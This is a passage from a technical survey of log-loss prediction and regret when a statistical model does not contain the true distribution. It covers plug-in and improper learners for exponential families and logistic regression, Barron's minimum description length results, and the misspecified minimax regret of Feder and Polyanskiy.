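In regression, the effective dimension also depends on where the model fits badly. Suppose a model predicts that Y is normal with mean θx and variance 1, but Y = X² − 1 without noise, where X has a standard normal distribution. The best coefficient is zero, J is 1, and K is the expectation of (X² − 1)²X², which is 10. The average squared error of the best hypothesis is 2. K is five times as large because the largest errors occur at extreme inputs, which affect the fitted slope most.

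The effective dimension can also be smaller than d. If the data in the normal example had variance ¼, the excess risk would be 1/(8n), a quarter of the well-specified value.

These formulas assume that θ* is unique, that it lies in the interior of the class, and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. The coin with a 0.9 probability of heads breaks the second assumption, because the best permitted value, 0.75, is at the edge of the class. The two-coin class breaks the first assumption when the true coin is fair, and it produces the slow rate when the true coin is slightly biased.

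### Plug-in prediction online

An online learner can refit the model after every outcome and use the new θ̂ to forecast the next one. After i outcomes its expected excess risk is about c/(2i), where c is the effective dimension, so its expected regret over n rounds is about (c/2) ln n.

Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, proved this for one-parameter exponential families. These include the Poisson and geometric distributions and the normal distribution with a fixed variance. In each family, the likelihood depends on the data only through the average of some statistic X, which is often the outcome itself, and maximum likelihood matches the model's mean of X to that average. The expected regret is

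(c/2) ln n + O(1), with c = Var_P(X)/Var_θ*(X),

where O(1) is a term that stays bounded as n grows. The ratio compares the true variance of X with its variance under the best hypothesis. For the standard families, the theorem requires little more than a finite fourth moment. The learner also adds an invented first outcome to the data, so that its early forecasts cannot give any possible outcome a probability of zero.

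For the normal model with data of variance 9, the main term of the regret after 1,000 outcomes is 31 nats, compared with 3.5 in a well-specified model. Feder and Polyanskiy point out that the ratio between these terms has no upper limit. It can also be zero. For example, if every outcome is 4, a Poisson model's estimated mean is correct after one observation and its regret stops growing.

This behaviour matters when researchers choose between models by comparing their total log-loss. Suppose the candidates are the Poisson and geometric families, and the data have mean 4. With this mean, a Poisson distribution has variance 4 and a geometric one has variance 20. The Poisson model therefore has c = 5 and a larger regret than usual on geometric data, while the geometric model has c = 0.2 and a smaller regret than usual on Poisson data, so both effects favour the geometric model. The difference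 in approximation error grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs this bias. In Grünwald and de Rooij's experiments, however, the rate of wrong choices fell more slowly than with other methods.

They conjectured that no other way of estimating θ would avoid the problem. Grünwald and Kotłowski proved the conjecture for one-parameter exponential families in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010). They considered data from a second exponential family with the same statistic X but a larger variance. Any sequence of estimates of the mean defines a plug-in predictor for each family. By a theorem of Jorma Rissanen, the regret of any predictor under the data-generating family is at least about ½ ln n at almost every value of the mean. Near the true mean, an error of a given size adds c times as much regret under the model as under the data-generating family.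 The regret under the model is therefore at least about (c/2) ln n.

The word "almost" is needed because a learner can make a lucky guess. For example, one that always guesses 4 has no regret when the mean is 4. The only exception among the common families is the full Bernoulli class, which is always well-specified because it contains every distribution over two outcomes.

A learner can avoid the factor c by stepping slightly outside the model. Grünwald and Kotłowski multiply the fitted distribution by

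(1 + (x − μ̂)²/(2nv)) / (1 + 1/(2n)),

where μ̂ is the estimated mean and v is the model's variance at that mean. This moves a little probability from the centre to the tails. For the normal model after 100 observations, the density of an outcome 3 units from the mean rises by about 4%, while the density at the mean falls by about 0.5%. When the data are more spread out than the model, outcomes in the tails occur more often than the model predicts, and the adjustment gains c/(2n) on average. The denominator costs 1/(2n). Adding both to the plug-in predictor's excess risk of c/(2n) leaves 1/(2n), and the total regret returns to ½ ln n. A Bayes mixture also cancels the factor tr(J⁻¹K), as we explain in a later section.

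### Logistic regression

Logistic regression forecasts a label y of +1 or −1 from an input vector x with the probability

p_θ(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−y θᵀx)).

Here θᵀx is the log-odds of the label +1. Assume that inputs have length at most 1 and coefficient vectors have length at most B, so the log-odds lie between −B and B.

When a forecast is confident and wrong, the log-loss is almost linear in the log-odds. If the label that occurs had forecast log-odds of −12, raising them by 1 lowers the loss by about 1 nat, but the curvature is only about 0.000006. Such examples add a lot to K and almost nothing to J. In a well-specified model they are as rare as the forecast implies, about six in a million. Under misspecification they can be far more common, and the effective dimension can then be exponentially large in B.

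Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, built a hard problem from three inputs with two coordinates each. With B = 20, it looks like this:

- About 98% of examples have the input (0, 1/20) and the label +1. Forecasting them well requires a large second coefficient.
- The other 2% have the input (−1, 1)/√2 or (1, 1)/√2, which we call left and right, and the label −1. A large second coefficient makes the forecasts for both confidently wrong.

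The best compromise for the second coefficient is about 18, which leaves a loss of 12.7 nats on each of the rare examples. Raising the first coefficient lowers the loss on left examples and raises it by almost the same amount on right examples, so its best value depends on which kind is more common. Determining this is the biased-coin problem again, except that only a fraction of order 1/B of the examples serve as coin tosses. If the bias is ε, a wrong answer adds about ε to the loss, and a learner needs about B/ε² examples to avoid it.

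Hazan and colleagues concluded that, with at least two coefficients, every proper learner has an expected excess risk of at least order

√(B/n)

on some distribution, as long as n is no larger than about e^B. Projected gradient descent, which makes a small correction to θ after each example and keeps it within length B, achieves B/√n. With only one coefficient, the best rate in the same range of n is n^(−2/3).

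This bound is compatible with an eventual 1/n rate. If left and right examples are equally common, the best first coefficient is zero and the effective dimension is about 340,000. The excess risk of maximum likelihood then eventually falls as about 170,000/n, so reaching 0.001 would take about 170 million examples. For a well-specified model with two coefficients, the same formula gives 1,000 examples. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) also traces the lower bound to misspecification, and reports that large coefficients affect parameter estimation very differently when the model is well specified.

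### Models that are only slightly wrong

Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, ask how wrong a model has to be for this to happen. They measure misspecification by γ, the total variation distance between the true distribution and some distribution in the model. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If γ is 0.01, changing about one example in a hundred can turn data from the model into data from the true distribution.

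For logistic regression with B of at least 1, they proved that the worst-case expected excess risk of every proper learner is at least a constant times

min{ √(γB/n), e^(2B/5)/n }.

For fixed B, this corresponds to a regret of order √(γn) over n rounds. Because the bound scales with the square root of γ, a model that is wrong on 1% of examples still has a tenth of the bound for an arbitrarily wrong one. The second term becomes the smaller one when n exceeds about e^(4B/5)/(γB), which is tens of billions of examples for B = 30 and γ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

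The general theorem covers losses that depend on θ only through θᵀx and are smooth and convex in θᵀx. Its lower bound is large when the loss can be steep where its curvature is small. Poisson and geometric regression have this property, and Marsden and colleagues obtained similar bounds for them when the outcomes are bounded. In linear regression with normal noise, the curvature is constant, so proper learners keep the 1/n rate for every γ, with a constant that depends on the range of the outcomes.

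Misspecification can change the exponent of n when forecasts from one of these models are scored with a different rule, such as the quadratic or Brier score. This score measures the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. It is not convex in θᵀx, and at some points it has a slope but no curvature. The excess risk of proper learners then cannot shrink faster than n^(−3/4) for any γ above zero, even when B is small. An improper learner that averages the hypotheses has an excess risk of order (d ln n)/n under the same score.

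### Averaging instead of choosing

The lower bounds for logistic regression apply only to proper learners. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in another paper titled *Logistic Regression*, avoided them by using exponential weighting over all coefficient vectors θ of length at most B. Under log-loss with η = 1, each θ is weighted in proportion to the probability it gave the labels so far, so the forecast is a Bayes mixture with a uniform prior. The mixture's log-odds are generally not a linear function of the input, so the forecast lies outside the class.

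The regret bound follows from a short calculation. The probability that the mixture gives to all n labels is the average, over the initial weights, of the probabilities that the individual hypotheses give them. Consider the vectors (1 − ε)θ* + εθ, where θ ranges over the whole class. They make up a share ε^d of the class, and each lies within 2Bε of θ*. The logistic loss changes by at most 1 for each unit change in θ, so their total losses exceed that of θ* by at most 2nBε. These vectors alone give the mixture a total loss of at most

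(total loss of θ*) + 2nBε + d ln(1/ε).

Choosing ε = d/(2nB) limits the regret to d ln(2nB/d) + d. With d = 10, B = 20 and n = 10,000, this is about 116 nats. Projected gradient descent has regret of order B√n, which is 2,000 for the same values. The bound requires no assumption about the labels, so it holds for every sequence and every degree of misspecification.

In the problem with left and right inputs, suppose both are equally common. The coefficient vectors (8, 18) and (−8, 18) have nearly the same risk as the best hypothesis, (0, 18). Each has a loss of about 7 nats on one of the rare inputs and 18 on the other. Their equal mixture has a loss of about 7.8 nats on both, because an average of two probabilities is at least half of the larger one. The loss of (0, 18) is 12.7 nats on both. The mixture's loss is therefore about 5 nats lower on 2% of examples, so its excess risk is about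 −0.1.

Foster and colleagues also proved that every learner's regret must grow with ln B when B is large enough compared with √d ln n. Marsden and colleagues showed that no learner can improve on excess risk of order d/n even when the model is well-specified, so averaging is within a factor of about ln n of the best possible.

For a fixed distribution whose θ* meets the usual conditions, the averaged and plug-in forecasts eventually become almost identical. The remaining difference can still matter because excess risk is itself of order 1/n, and a small adjustment to the tails can change the constant in that rate.

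The drawback of averaging is the computation it requires. Sampling methods can approximate the weighted average in polynomial time, but Foster and colleagues do not consider the algorithm practical. Marsden and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation. It fits models by maximum likelihood to random subsets containing two-thirds of the data, then averages the models with weights based on their likelihoods. Their experiments with linear regression and handwritten digits supported the idea that averaging makes predictions more robust.

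### The sample minmax predictor

Mourtada and Gaïffas replaced sampling with refitting. To forecast the label of a new input x, their sample minmax predictor works as follows:

1. Add x to the training data with the label +1, refit the model, and record the probability that it gives to +1 at x.
2. Do the same with the label −1.
3. Divide both probabilities by their sum.

In symbols, if θ̂^(x,y) is the maximum likelihood estimate after adding the example (x, y), the forecast is

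p̃(y | x) = p_θ̂^(x,y)(y | x) / S, where S = Σ_y′ p_θ̂^(x,y′)(y′ | x).

Coin flips have no input, and for them the method gives Laplace's rule. After three heads in a row, refitting with a fourth head added gives heads a probability of 1, and refitting with a tail added instead gives tails a probability of ¼. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives heads a probability of 0.8.

The proof of its guarantee compares the predictor with the model refitted on the training data and the new example with its true label. This refitted model has the lowest average loss on all n + 1 examples, so it does at least as well on them as θ*. Because all the examples come from the same distribution, its expected loss on the new one is no higher than the risk of θ*. The learner cannot use this model, since it does not know the label, but its own loss is higher by exactly ln S. Hence

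expected excess risk ≤ E[ln S].

The argument does not require the model to contain the true distribution. If adding one example barely changes the fit, S is close to 1 and the bound is small.

For the normal model with variance 1, the predictor is a normal distribution centred on the sample average, with a standard deviation of 1 + 1/n. Its excess risk is at most ln(1 + 1/n) for any truth with a finite mean. When the data have variance 9 and n is 100, its expected excess risk is about −0.035, compared with 0.045 for the plug-in predictor. In linear regression, the predictor widens the forecast most at inputs where one new example would greatly change the fit. Its worst-case excess risk under misspecification is at most twice the best achievable in the well-specified case.

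For logistic regression, Mourtada and Gaïffas add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss when refitting, with λ = 2/(n + 1), and multiply each recorded probability by exp(−(λ/2)‖θ̂^(x,y)‖²) before normalising. The expected excess risk is then at most

(e·d + B²)/n,

where e is about 2.72. The only assumption about the distribution is that inputs have length at most 1. The bound grows with the square of B, while the bound for averaging grows with its logarithm but contains an extra ln n. With n = 10,000, d = 10 and B = 20, the bound is 0.043, compared with 0.012 for averaging. With d = 100 and B = 10, it is 0.037, compared with 0.086. Mourtada and Gaïffas regard a B of about √d as natural for inputs that vary by similar amounts in every direction, and the bound is then of order d/n.

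Each forecast requires fitting two logistic regressions, which can start from the model already fitted to the training data. This takes much less computation than sampling but more than maximum likelihood, which needs no refitting at prediction time. If the data are so sparse that a flat boundary could separate the two labels whichever label the new input had, the unpenalised version gives each label a probability of ½. Maximum likelihood gives one of them a probability of 1, depending on an arbitrary choice of boundary.

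The guarantee holds only on average over samples, unlike the guarantee for the midpoint method of van der Hoeven and colleagues. Foster and colleagues made the flawed high-probability claim that we mentioned with that method, and Mourtada and Gaïffas pointed out the apparent error.

Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, adapted the idea of invented examples to online prediction. Before each forecast, their algorithm adds the new input to the fitting problem with both labels. If the forecast is confidently wrong, the fit has already taken the true label into account, while the false label has had little effect. The regret is of order dB ln(Bn), which is worse than that of averaging by a factor of about B, but the algorithm avoids both the exponential dependence on B and the need for sampling.

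## Barron's treatment of models that do not contain the truth

Maximum likelihood takes one model as given and looks for the best hypothesis in it. Andrew Barron's work from the late 1980s onward starts instead from a long list of candidate distributions, some simple and some complicated, without assuming that any of them is true. The problem is then to decide how complicated a candidate the data can support. Barron's early bounds limit how far the estimate is from the truth. He and Jun'ichi Takeuchi later addressed regret against the best hypothesis in a wrong model in a 1998 conference paper.

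### The index of resolvability

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, studied estimators that choose the distribution that gives the shortest description of the data. Each description first names a candidate distribution q, which takes L(q) nats, and then encodes the outcomes yⁿ with a code matched to q, which takes log 1/q(yⁿ) nats, ignoring rounding. Data that q makes likely therefore get short encodings. The name lengths must satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ e^(−L(q)) ≤ 1, so only a few candidates can have short names. The estimator picks the candidate q̂ with the smallest total, L(q) + log 1/q(yⁿ).

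The index of resolvability is

min over q of { L(q)/n + D(P‖q) }.

A complicated candidate may be close to the truth P but needs a longer description, and the extra length matters less as n grows. The paper's introduction misprinted the formula, with the divergence inside the denominator. Barron and Cover (1991) corrected this in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*.

Suppose the candidates for the coin with a 0.9 probability of heads are the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. None of them equals 0.9. Naming a fraction with denominator 2^k can take (2k − 1) ln 2 nats, so ½ takes 0.7 nats, ¾ takes 2.1 and 7/8 takes 3.5. With 10 tosses, the minimum is at ¾ and the index is 0.28. With 100 tosses, the minimum is at 7/8 and the index is 0.038. With 10,000 tosses, the minimum is at 29/32 and the index is 0.00085.

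The index bounds the redundancy, which is the expected extra description length compared with a code matched to P. For any fixed q, the expected extra length is L(q) + nD(P‖q). The estimator uses the shortest description of the actual data, so its expected description length is at most that of the best fixed q. Dividing the expected extra length for the best fixed q by n gives the index.

Barron and Cover proved that the index also bounds the rate at which the estimate converges. A short argument shows why, for a version of the estimator that counts each L(q) twice. Let A(P, q) be the sum of √(P(y)q(y)) over all outcomes, which is 1 when q equals P and smaller otherwise. The expected value of √(q(Yⁿ)/P(Yⁿ)) is at most A(P, q)ⁿ, so

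Σ e^(−L(q)) √(q(Yⁿ)/P(Yⁿ)) / A(P, q)ⁿ

has an expected value of at most 1, by the Kraft inequality. The term for q̂ is no larger than the whole sum, so its logarithm has an expected value of at most zero. Rearranging gives

E[−2 ln A(P, q̂)] ≤ min over q of { 2L(q)/n + D(P‖q) }.

No step of the proof requires P to be on the list. But the two sides of the bound measure distance differently, which limits what it can establish about a fixed, misspecified class. Suppose the list contains only fractions between ¼ and ¾. As n grows, the right-hand side falls to the approximation error, 0.072, while the left-hand side is 0.041 when q̂ is ¾, the best candidate. The bound holds, but because of the gap between these values it does not show that q̂ ever settles on ¾. It controls the total error, up to the difference in how the two sides measure distance, and is most useful when the list contains increasingly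 good approximations to the truth.

### Letting the model grow

Barron used this trade-off between approximation and complexity in several problems that Klusowski, Kontoyiannis and Rush describe in *Information Theory, Probability and Statistical Learning*, the editorial to a volume in Barron's honour. In a 1991 paper with Chyong-Hwa Sheu, the model describes the logarithm of a density by a combination of m polynomials, splines or waves. Each such model is an exponential family, and for these families the total error splits exactly:

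D(P‖P_θ) = D(P‖P_θ*) + D(P_θ*‖P_θ).

The split holds because the log-ratio of P_θ* to P_θ depends on the data only through the model's m statistics, whose means are the same under P and P_θ*. If the true log-density has r square-integrable derivatives, the approximation error is of order m^(−2r) and the estimation error is of order m/n. Choosing m near n^(1/(2r+1)) balances them and gives a total error of order

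n^(−2r/(2r+1)).

With r = 2 and 10,000 observations, this gives about six functions and an error of about 0.0006, ignoring constants. None of these models contains the true density, but the best rate for densities this smooth comes from using a model whose approximation error roughly equals its estimation error.

Barron's neural network bounds concern squared loss and a network with one hidden layer of m units. The target function f has d inputs, and its complexity is

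C = ∫ |ω| |f̃(ω)| dω,

where f̃ is the Fourier transform, which describes f as a combination of waves, and ω is a wave's frequency. A function with a lot of fine detail has a large C. In 1993 Barron proved that some network with m units has a squared error of order C²/m. The proof writes f as an average over infinitely many units, each with outputs of order C, and draws m of them at random. The average of the draws has an expected squared error of order C²/m, so at least one set of m units must do that well. Expansions in a fixed set of functions typically have an error of order m^(−2/d). With d = 10, m = 100 and C = 1, this is 0.4, compared with 0.01 for the network.

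The 1994 follow-up added the error from estimating the network from n examples:

total error of order C²/m + (md ln n)/n.

The second term is again a description length divided by n, since the network has about md weights and each takes on the order of ln n nats to specify with suitable precision. Barron built the result on papers from 1989 and 1990 that had already bounded the risk of network estimators by an index of resolvability. The terms balance when m is about C√(n/(d ln n)), which gives a total error of order

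C√((d ln n)/n).

With 10 inputs, a million examples and C = 1, the best size is about 85 units and each term is about 0.012. With 3,072 inputs, as in the 32-by-32-pixel pictures discussed under very large classes, each term is about 0.2, and halving it takes a little over four times as many examples instead of 2^1,536 times as many. But this depends on C staying small. For the bell-shaped function exp(−‖x‖²/2), C is about √d, or 55 with 3,072 inputs, which makes the bound useless at a million examples.

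The estimation term falls almost as 1/n for a fixed m, even though the set of networks with m units is not convex and the estimate is one of them. This is consistent with the slow rate for proper learners in non-convex classes, because Barron's bound compares the estimate with f, not with the best network. The variance of the loss difference between any network and f is at most a constant times the squared distance between them, wherever f lies. Comparing with f multiplies the approximation error in the bound by a constant greater than 1, much like the factor of 1 + λ that removes the square root in classification.

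For mixture densities, Jonathan Li and Barron avoided the extra factor. A mixture is a weighted average of simple densities, such as bell curves with different centres. Their estimator adds one component at a time, choosing the component and its weight to make the likelihood as high as possible. If each component has d parameters and the ratios between component densities are bounded, the estimate with k components satisfies

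E[D(P‖P̂_k)] − D(P‖best mixture) ≤ a term of order 1/k + a term of order (kd ln n)/n.

The left-hand side is our excess risk, so the bound shows that the estimate approaches the best mixture even when P is nothing like a mixture. The 1/k term comes from convexity. Adding a component with weight α can reduce the gap to the best mixture by a fraction α, but adds an error of order α². With α = 2/(k + 1) at step k, the gap shrinks as 1/k. Choosing k to balance the bound's two terms gives a rate of √((d ln n)/n), as it does for networks.

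### One code for a whole model

The total regret of a sequence of forecasts is also a difference in code length, so coding theorists studied it before learning theorists did. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) survey this work in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*. They represent each parametric model by a single distribution Q, and the best model is the one whose Q gives the shortest code for the data. They argue that the statistician need not assume that the data are a sample from some true distribution, since a code length can be computed for any sequence.

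The natural target is the code length log 1/P_θ̂(yⁿ), where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate for the whole sequence. No code can reach this target on every sequence, because θ̂ is known only in hindsight. Yuri Shtarkov found the Q that minimises the largest excess over it, by dividing the maximised likelihood by its sum over all sequences zⁿ:

Q(yⁿ) = P_θ̂(yⁿ)(yⁿ) / Σ P_θ̂(zⁿ)(zⁿ).

This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. Its regret on every sequence is the logarithm of the denominator, which is the individual-sequence regret Γ_n(Θ). Any other distribution gives a lower probability to at least one sequence, so its regret on that sequence is higher.

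For two tosses of a coin, the maximised likelihood is 1 for two heads or two tails and ¼ for each mixed sequence. The denominator is 2.5, so the regret is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. Two Bayes mixtures come close to this:

| Distribution | Probability of two heads | Regret on two heads | Probability of a head then a tail | Regret on a head then a tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.400 | 0.92 | 0.100 | 0.92 |
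| Jeffreys mixture | 0.375 | 0.98 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| Uniform mixture (Laplace's rule) | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.167 | 0.41 |

NML is awkward for forecasting because its probabilities for the early outcomes can depend on the length of the whole sequence, and the sum over sequences can be hard to compute. A Bayes mixture, which averages P_θ(yⁿ) over θ with a prior w(θ), supplies forecasts one at a time. To see which prior to use, note that in a long sequence the likelihood is close to a bell curve around θ̂, with a width of order 1/√n in each direction. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times the prior density there times the volume under the curve. Taking logarithms gives

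regret ≈ (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln( |Î(θ̂)|^½ / w(θ̂) ),

where d is the number of parameters and Î(θ̂) is the empirical Fisher information, the average curvature of the log-loss on the sequence. This calculation is known as the Laplace approximation.

Harold Jeffreys's prior makes w(θ) proportional to |I(θ)|^½, where I(θ) is the Fisher information, the expected curvature when P_θ generates the data. If Î is close to I at θ̂, the dependence on θ̂ cancels and the regret is about the same for every sequence:

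(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ |I(θ)|^½ dθ.

This is also the asymptotic value of Γ_n(Θ) in smooth models. For a coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π. The formula gives 2.53 nats for 100 tosses, while the exact value is about 2.58. The integral measures how many hypotheses can be distinguished using the data. Limiting the coin to biases between 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the integral to π/3, which lowers the regret by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

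When the truth is in the model and the comparison is with θ* instead of θ̂, the minimax value is the capacity C_n(Θ). Bertrand Clarke and Barron found that it has the same form with n/2πe in place of n/2π. It is smaller by d/2 nats because θ̂ fits the sample better than θ* by that amount on average.

### Where the Jeffreys mixture falls short

The Jeffreys mixture is very close to NML on average but not on every sequence. If a coin lands heads every time, θ̂ is at the edge of the parameter range and half of the bell curve is missing. The mixture's regret is then about 0.35 nats above the minimax value, however long the sequence. Xie and Barron (2000) showed in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction* that slight modifications of the prior fix this for independent outcomes from any finite alphabet. Takeuchi and Barron (2024) explain in *Asymptotically Minimax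 Regret by Bayes Mixtures* that such modifications work by putting more prior weight near the edge.

A harder problem appears away from the edges, when Î differs from I. In an exponential family the two are equal at θ̂ for every sequence. In other families they can differ, which leaves an extra

½ ln( |Î(θ̂)| / |I(θ̂)| )

in the regret. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, shows how this happens. If its centre θ is unknown, its Fisher information is always ½. But suppose that all the outcomes in a sequence are nearly identical, which is extremely unlikely under any Cauchy distribution. The average curvature at θ̂ is then about 2, and the regret is ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats, higher than for a typical sequence.

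The problem matters more when the data come from a distribution outside the model. The average curvature then approaches J, the expected curvature under the true distribution. J can differ from I(θ*), so the gap need not shrink as the data accumulate. For a source whose outcomes cluster tightly around one value, the Cauchy model's extra 0.69 nats would be the normal result rather than a rare one.

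No other prior on the family solves the problem. Takeuchi and Barron prove that, for general smooth families outside the exponential type, every Bayes mixture confined to the family has a worst-case regret above the minimax value. They therefore enlarge the family by exponential tilting:

P_θ,β(yⁿ) = P_θ(yⁿ) exp( nβ·(Î(θ) − I(θ)) − ψ_n(θ, β) ).

Here β is a d × d matrix, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ψ_n makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0 this is the original distribution. Other values of β shift probability towards sequences whose curvature is unusual in a particular direction. The prior puts most of its weight on the Jeffreys prior with β = 0 and spreads a small remainder over values of β near zero.

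In the Cauchy example, β is a single number. Setting it to 0.1 raises the log-probability of the clustered sequence by 0.1 × (2 − ½) = 0.15 nats per outcome, less about 0.003 for normalisation. Over 100 outcomes the gain is almost 15 nats. Giving the tilted distributions a total weight of one in a thousand lowers the log-probability by 6.9 nats regardless of the sequence's length, and spreading that weight over θ and β lowers it further by an amount that grows only with ln n. The gain therefore exceeds these losses in a long enough sequence, and the extra 0.69 nats disappears. On ordinary sequences, the only loss comes from the slightly smaller weight on the original family.

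Takeuchi and Barron prove that the enlarged mixture reaches the minimax value asymptotically when θ̂ stays away from the edges of the parameter space. They check their conditions for several kinds of non-exponential family, including mixture families and models of contaminated data. When the model is a curved subset of a larger exponential family, the larger family can replace the tilted one. Barron and Takeuchi had outlined the tilting and the small prior weight much earlier, in the 1998 workshop paper *Mixture models achieving optimal coding regret*.

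### The robust codes of 1998

Later that year, Takeuchi and Barron presented "Robustly minimax codes for universal data compression" at a symposium in Japan. They let the source lie outside the model and compared the code with the best hypothesis inside it. Feder and Polyanskiy point out that this criterion is expected regret against θ* for the worst source in Φ, and Vituri and Feder credit the paper with introducing the framework. Barron's Killarney paper and his survey with Rissanen and Yu, also published in 1998, did not introduce it, because the Killarney paper is about individual sequences and the expected regrets in the survey are taken under distributions from the model.

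The claim to priority is narrow. Shtarkov's NML had already covered every possible source by guarding against every sequence. The index of resolvability allowed for a source outside the list of candidates but measured the estimate's distance from the true distribution. A set Φ between these extremes, together with regret against θ*, was new in 1998.

Feder and Polyanskiy report that the paper's methods apply only to models with finitely many parameters and to restricted sets of sources, which exclude the agnostic case of all i.i.d. distributions. The paper contains only proof sketches, and the versions they found online state different conditions on Φ. One of its authors told them that a fuller version was still in preparation. Apart from a few related results, the problem then received little attention until 2021.

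For smooth models, the theory of the 1990s had already confined the minimax misspecified regret to a narrow range. It lies between C_n(Θ) and Γ_n(Θ), which differ by about d/2 nats however long the sequence. With 10 parameters, misspecification can therefore add at most about 5 nats to the total minimax regret, so the leading term, (d/2) ln n, stays the same and only the constant was still unknown.

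Rissanen (2000), in *A generalized minmax bound for universal coding*, compared codes with the hindsight target log 1/P_θ̂(Yⁿ) when the source lies outside the model class. He showed that NML minimises the expected excess over this target for the worst such source, and that essentially the same value is a lower bound for every code under almost all of the sources that make the target shortest on average. The upper bound holds because NML has regret Γ_n on every sequence, and therefore on average under every source.

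The learner's regret is smaller against θ* than against θ̂, by an amount that depends on the source. In smooth models, the log loss of θ̂ on the sample is lower than that of θ* by about tr(J⁻¹K)/2 nats on average, so the expected regret of NML against θ* is Γ_n minus that amount. For the normal model with variance 1, this regret is Γ_n − ½, the capacity, when the data also have variance 1. When the data have variance ¼, it is Γ_n − ⅛, which is three-eighths of a nat above the capacity. Rissanen's theorem does not determine whether another code could remove this excess, because it concerns regret against θ̂, the best fit in hindsight.

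## Cumulative log-loss regret when the data come from a larger class

When data are less spread out than under the normal model with variance 1, normalised maximum likelihood (NML) has an expected regret above the capacity C_n(Θ). In 2021 Feder and Polyanskiy found a predictor whose worst-case expected regret approaches C_n(Θ) if the means in Θ fill a bounded region, even when the independent outcomes can come from any distribution. For this model, misspecification therefore adds nothing to the minimax regret in the long run. How far this extends to other models is only partly known.

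### Between capacity and individual-sequence regret

The misspecified minimax regret is

F_n(Θ, Φ) = min over Q of max over P in Φ of [ D(Pⁿ‖Q) − n·D(P‖Θ) ].

Here Q can be any assignment of probabilities to sequences of n outcomes, and D(P‖Θ) is the approximation error, the smallest divergence from P to a member of Θ. The learner chooses Q knowing Θ and Φ but not P.

If Φ equals Θ, the approximation error is zero and F_n is the capacity. If Φ contains every distribution over sequences, including those with dependent outcomes, F_n is the individual-sequence regret Γ_n(Θ). Enlarging Φ can't reduce the worst-case regret of any Q, so

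C_n(Θ) ≤ F_n(Θ, Φ) ≤ Γ_n(Θ).

When Θ is the set of coins with a probability of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, and Φ is the set of all coins, the three quantities for two tosses are about 0.23, 0.37 and 0.49 nats. For a single toss, F_1 equals Γ_1 because every distribution over one toss is that of some coin in Φ.

### The worst-case prior

F_n has a second formula, which describes the hardest mix of sources for the learner. The derivation has three steps:

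1. For a fixed Q, replace the worst P in Φ with the worst prior π over Φ. This changes nothing, because an average regret cannot exceed the largest one.
2. Exchange the minimum over Q and the maximum over π. A minimax theorem allows this under mild conditions, since the average regret is linear in π and convex in Q.
3. For a fixed π, choose the best Q. This is the Bayes mixture Q_π of the sources, because any other Q adds D(Q_π‖Q) to the average regret.

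Write φ for a source drawn from π. The average of D(P_φⁿ‖Q_π) is the mutual information I(φ; Yⁿ), which measures how much the sequence reveals about its source. Hence

F_n(Θ, Φ) = max over π of [ I(φ; Yⁿ) − n·E_π D(P_φ‖Θ) ].

Without the second term, this would be the capacity of Φ. The second term is a penalty for using sources that Θ approximates badly.

With one toss, the worst prior for the coin class gives equal weight to a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The toss identifies the coin, which gives 0.69 nats of information, and the penalty is 0.29. With two tosses, the worst prior is on coins with probabilities of heads of about 0.11 and 0.89, the information is 0.49 nats, and the penalty is 0.12.

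The worst prior keeps moving towards Θ as n grows, because the penalty is proportional to n while the information grows only as ln n. With 1,000 tosses, the capacity of all coins exceeds that of Θ by about 1.1 nats. Since F_n is at least C_n(Θ), the average penalty under the worst prior can't exceed this difference. The penalty for a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads is 72 nats, so coins at least this far outside Θ can have at most about 1.5% of the prior weight.

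Feder and Polyanskiy gave a rigorous version of the formula when F_n and every D(P‖Θ) in Φ are finite, and proved that the optimal predictor is then unique. Painsky and Feder (2021), in *Robust Universal Inference*, derived the same formula for bounded classes at any sample size. They also adapted the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which computes the capacity of a communication channel, to compute F_n. Their algorithm starts from any prior that covers Φ, then repeatedly multiplies each source's weight by the exponential of that source's regret under the current mixture and rescales the weights to sum to 1. At each stage, F_n lies between the average regret under the current prior and the largest regret of any source.

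The method was also applied to classes chosen from the data. In one experiment, Θ was a 95% confidence interval for the mean, computed from a small sample from a normal distribution, and the goal was to find the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret on a new outcome. The worst-case prior put weight on means outside the interval, as the coin example would suggest for a single outcome. Over 10,000 repetitions, the resulting predictor was somewhat less accurate than maximum likelihood on average but much better on the worst samples. An ordinary mixture over the interval lost less accuracy on average but improved less on the worst samples, and NML fell between these two predictors.

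### Normal outcomes with an unknown mean

Feder and Polyanskiy's main theorem concerns normal distributions in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction and a mean in a closed, bounded set Θ of positive volume. For this class

C_n(Θ) = (d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ln Vol(Θ) + o(1),

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows, and Γ_n(Θ) is larger by d/2 + o(1). They proved that, when the outcomes are i.i.d. from any distribution,

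F_n = C_n(Θ) + o(1).

For one mean between −1 and 1 and 1,000 outcomes, C_n is about 2.7 nats and Γ_n is about 3.3 nats. The theorem covers sources with infinite variance, for which both the learner and the best hypothesis have infinite expected loss. Feder and Polyanskiy therefore define regret as the expectation of the difference between the two losses on each sequence.

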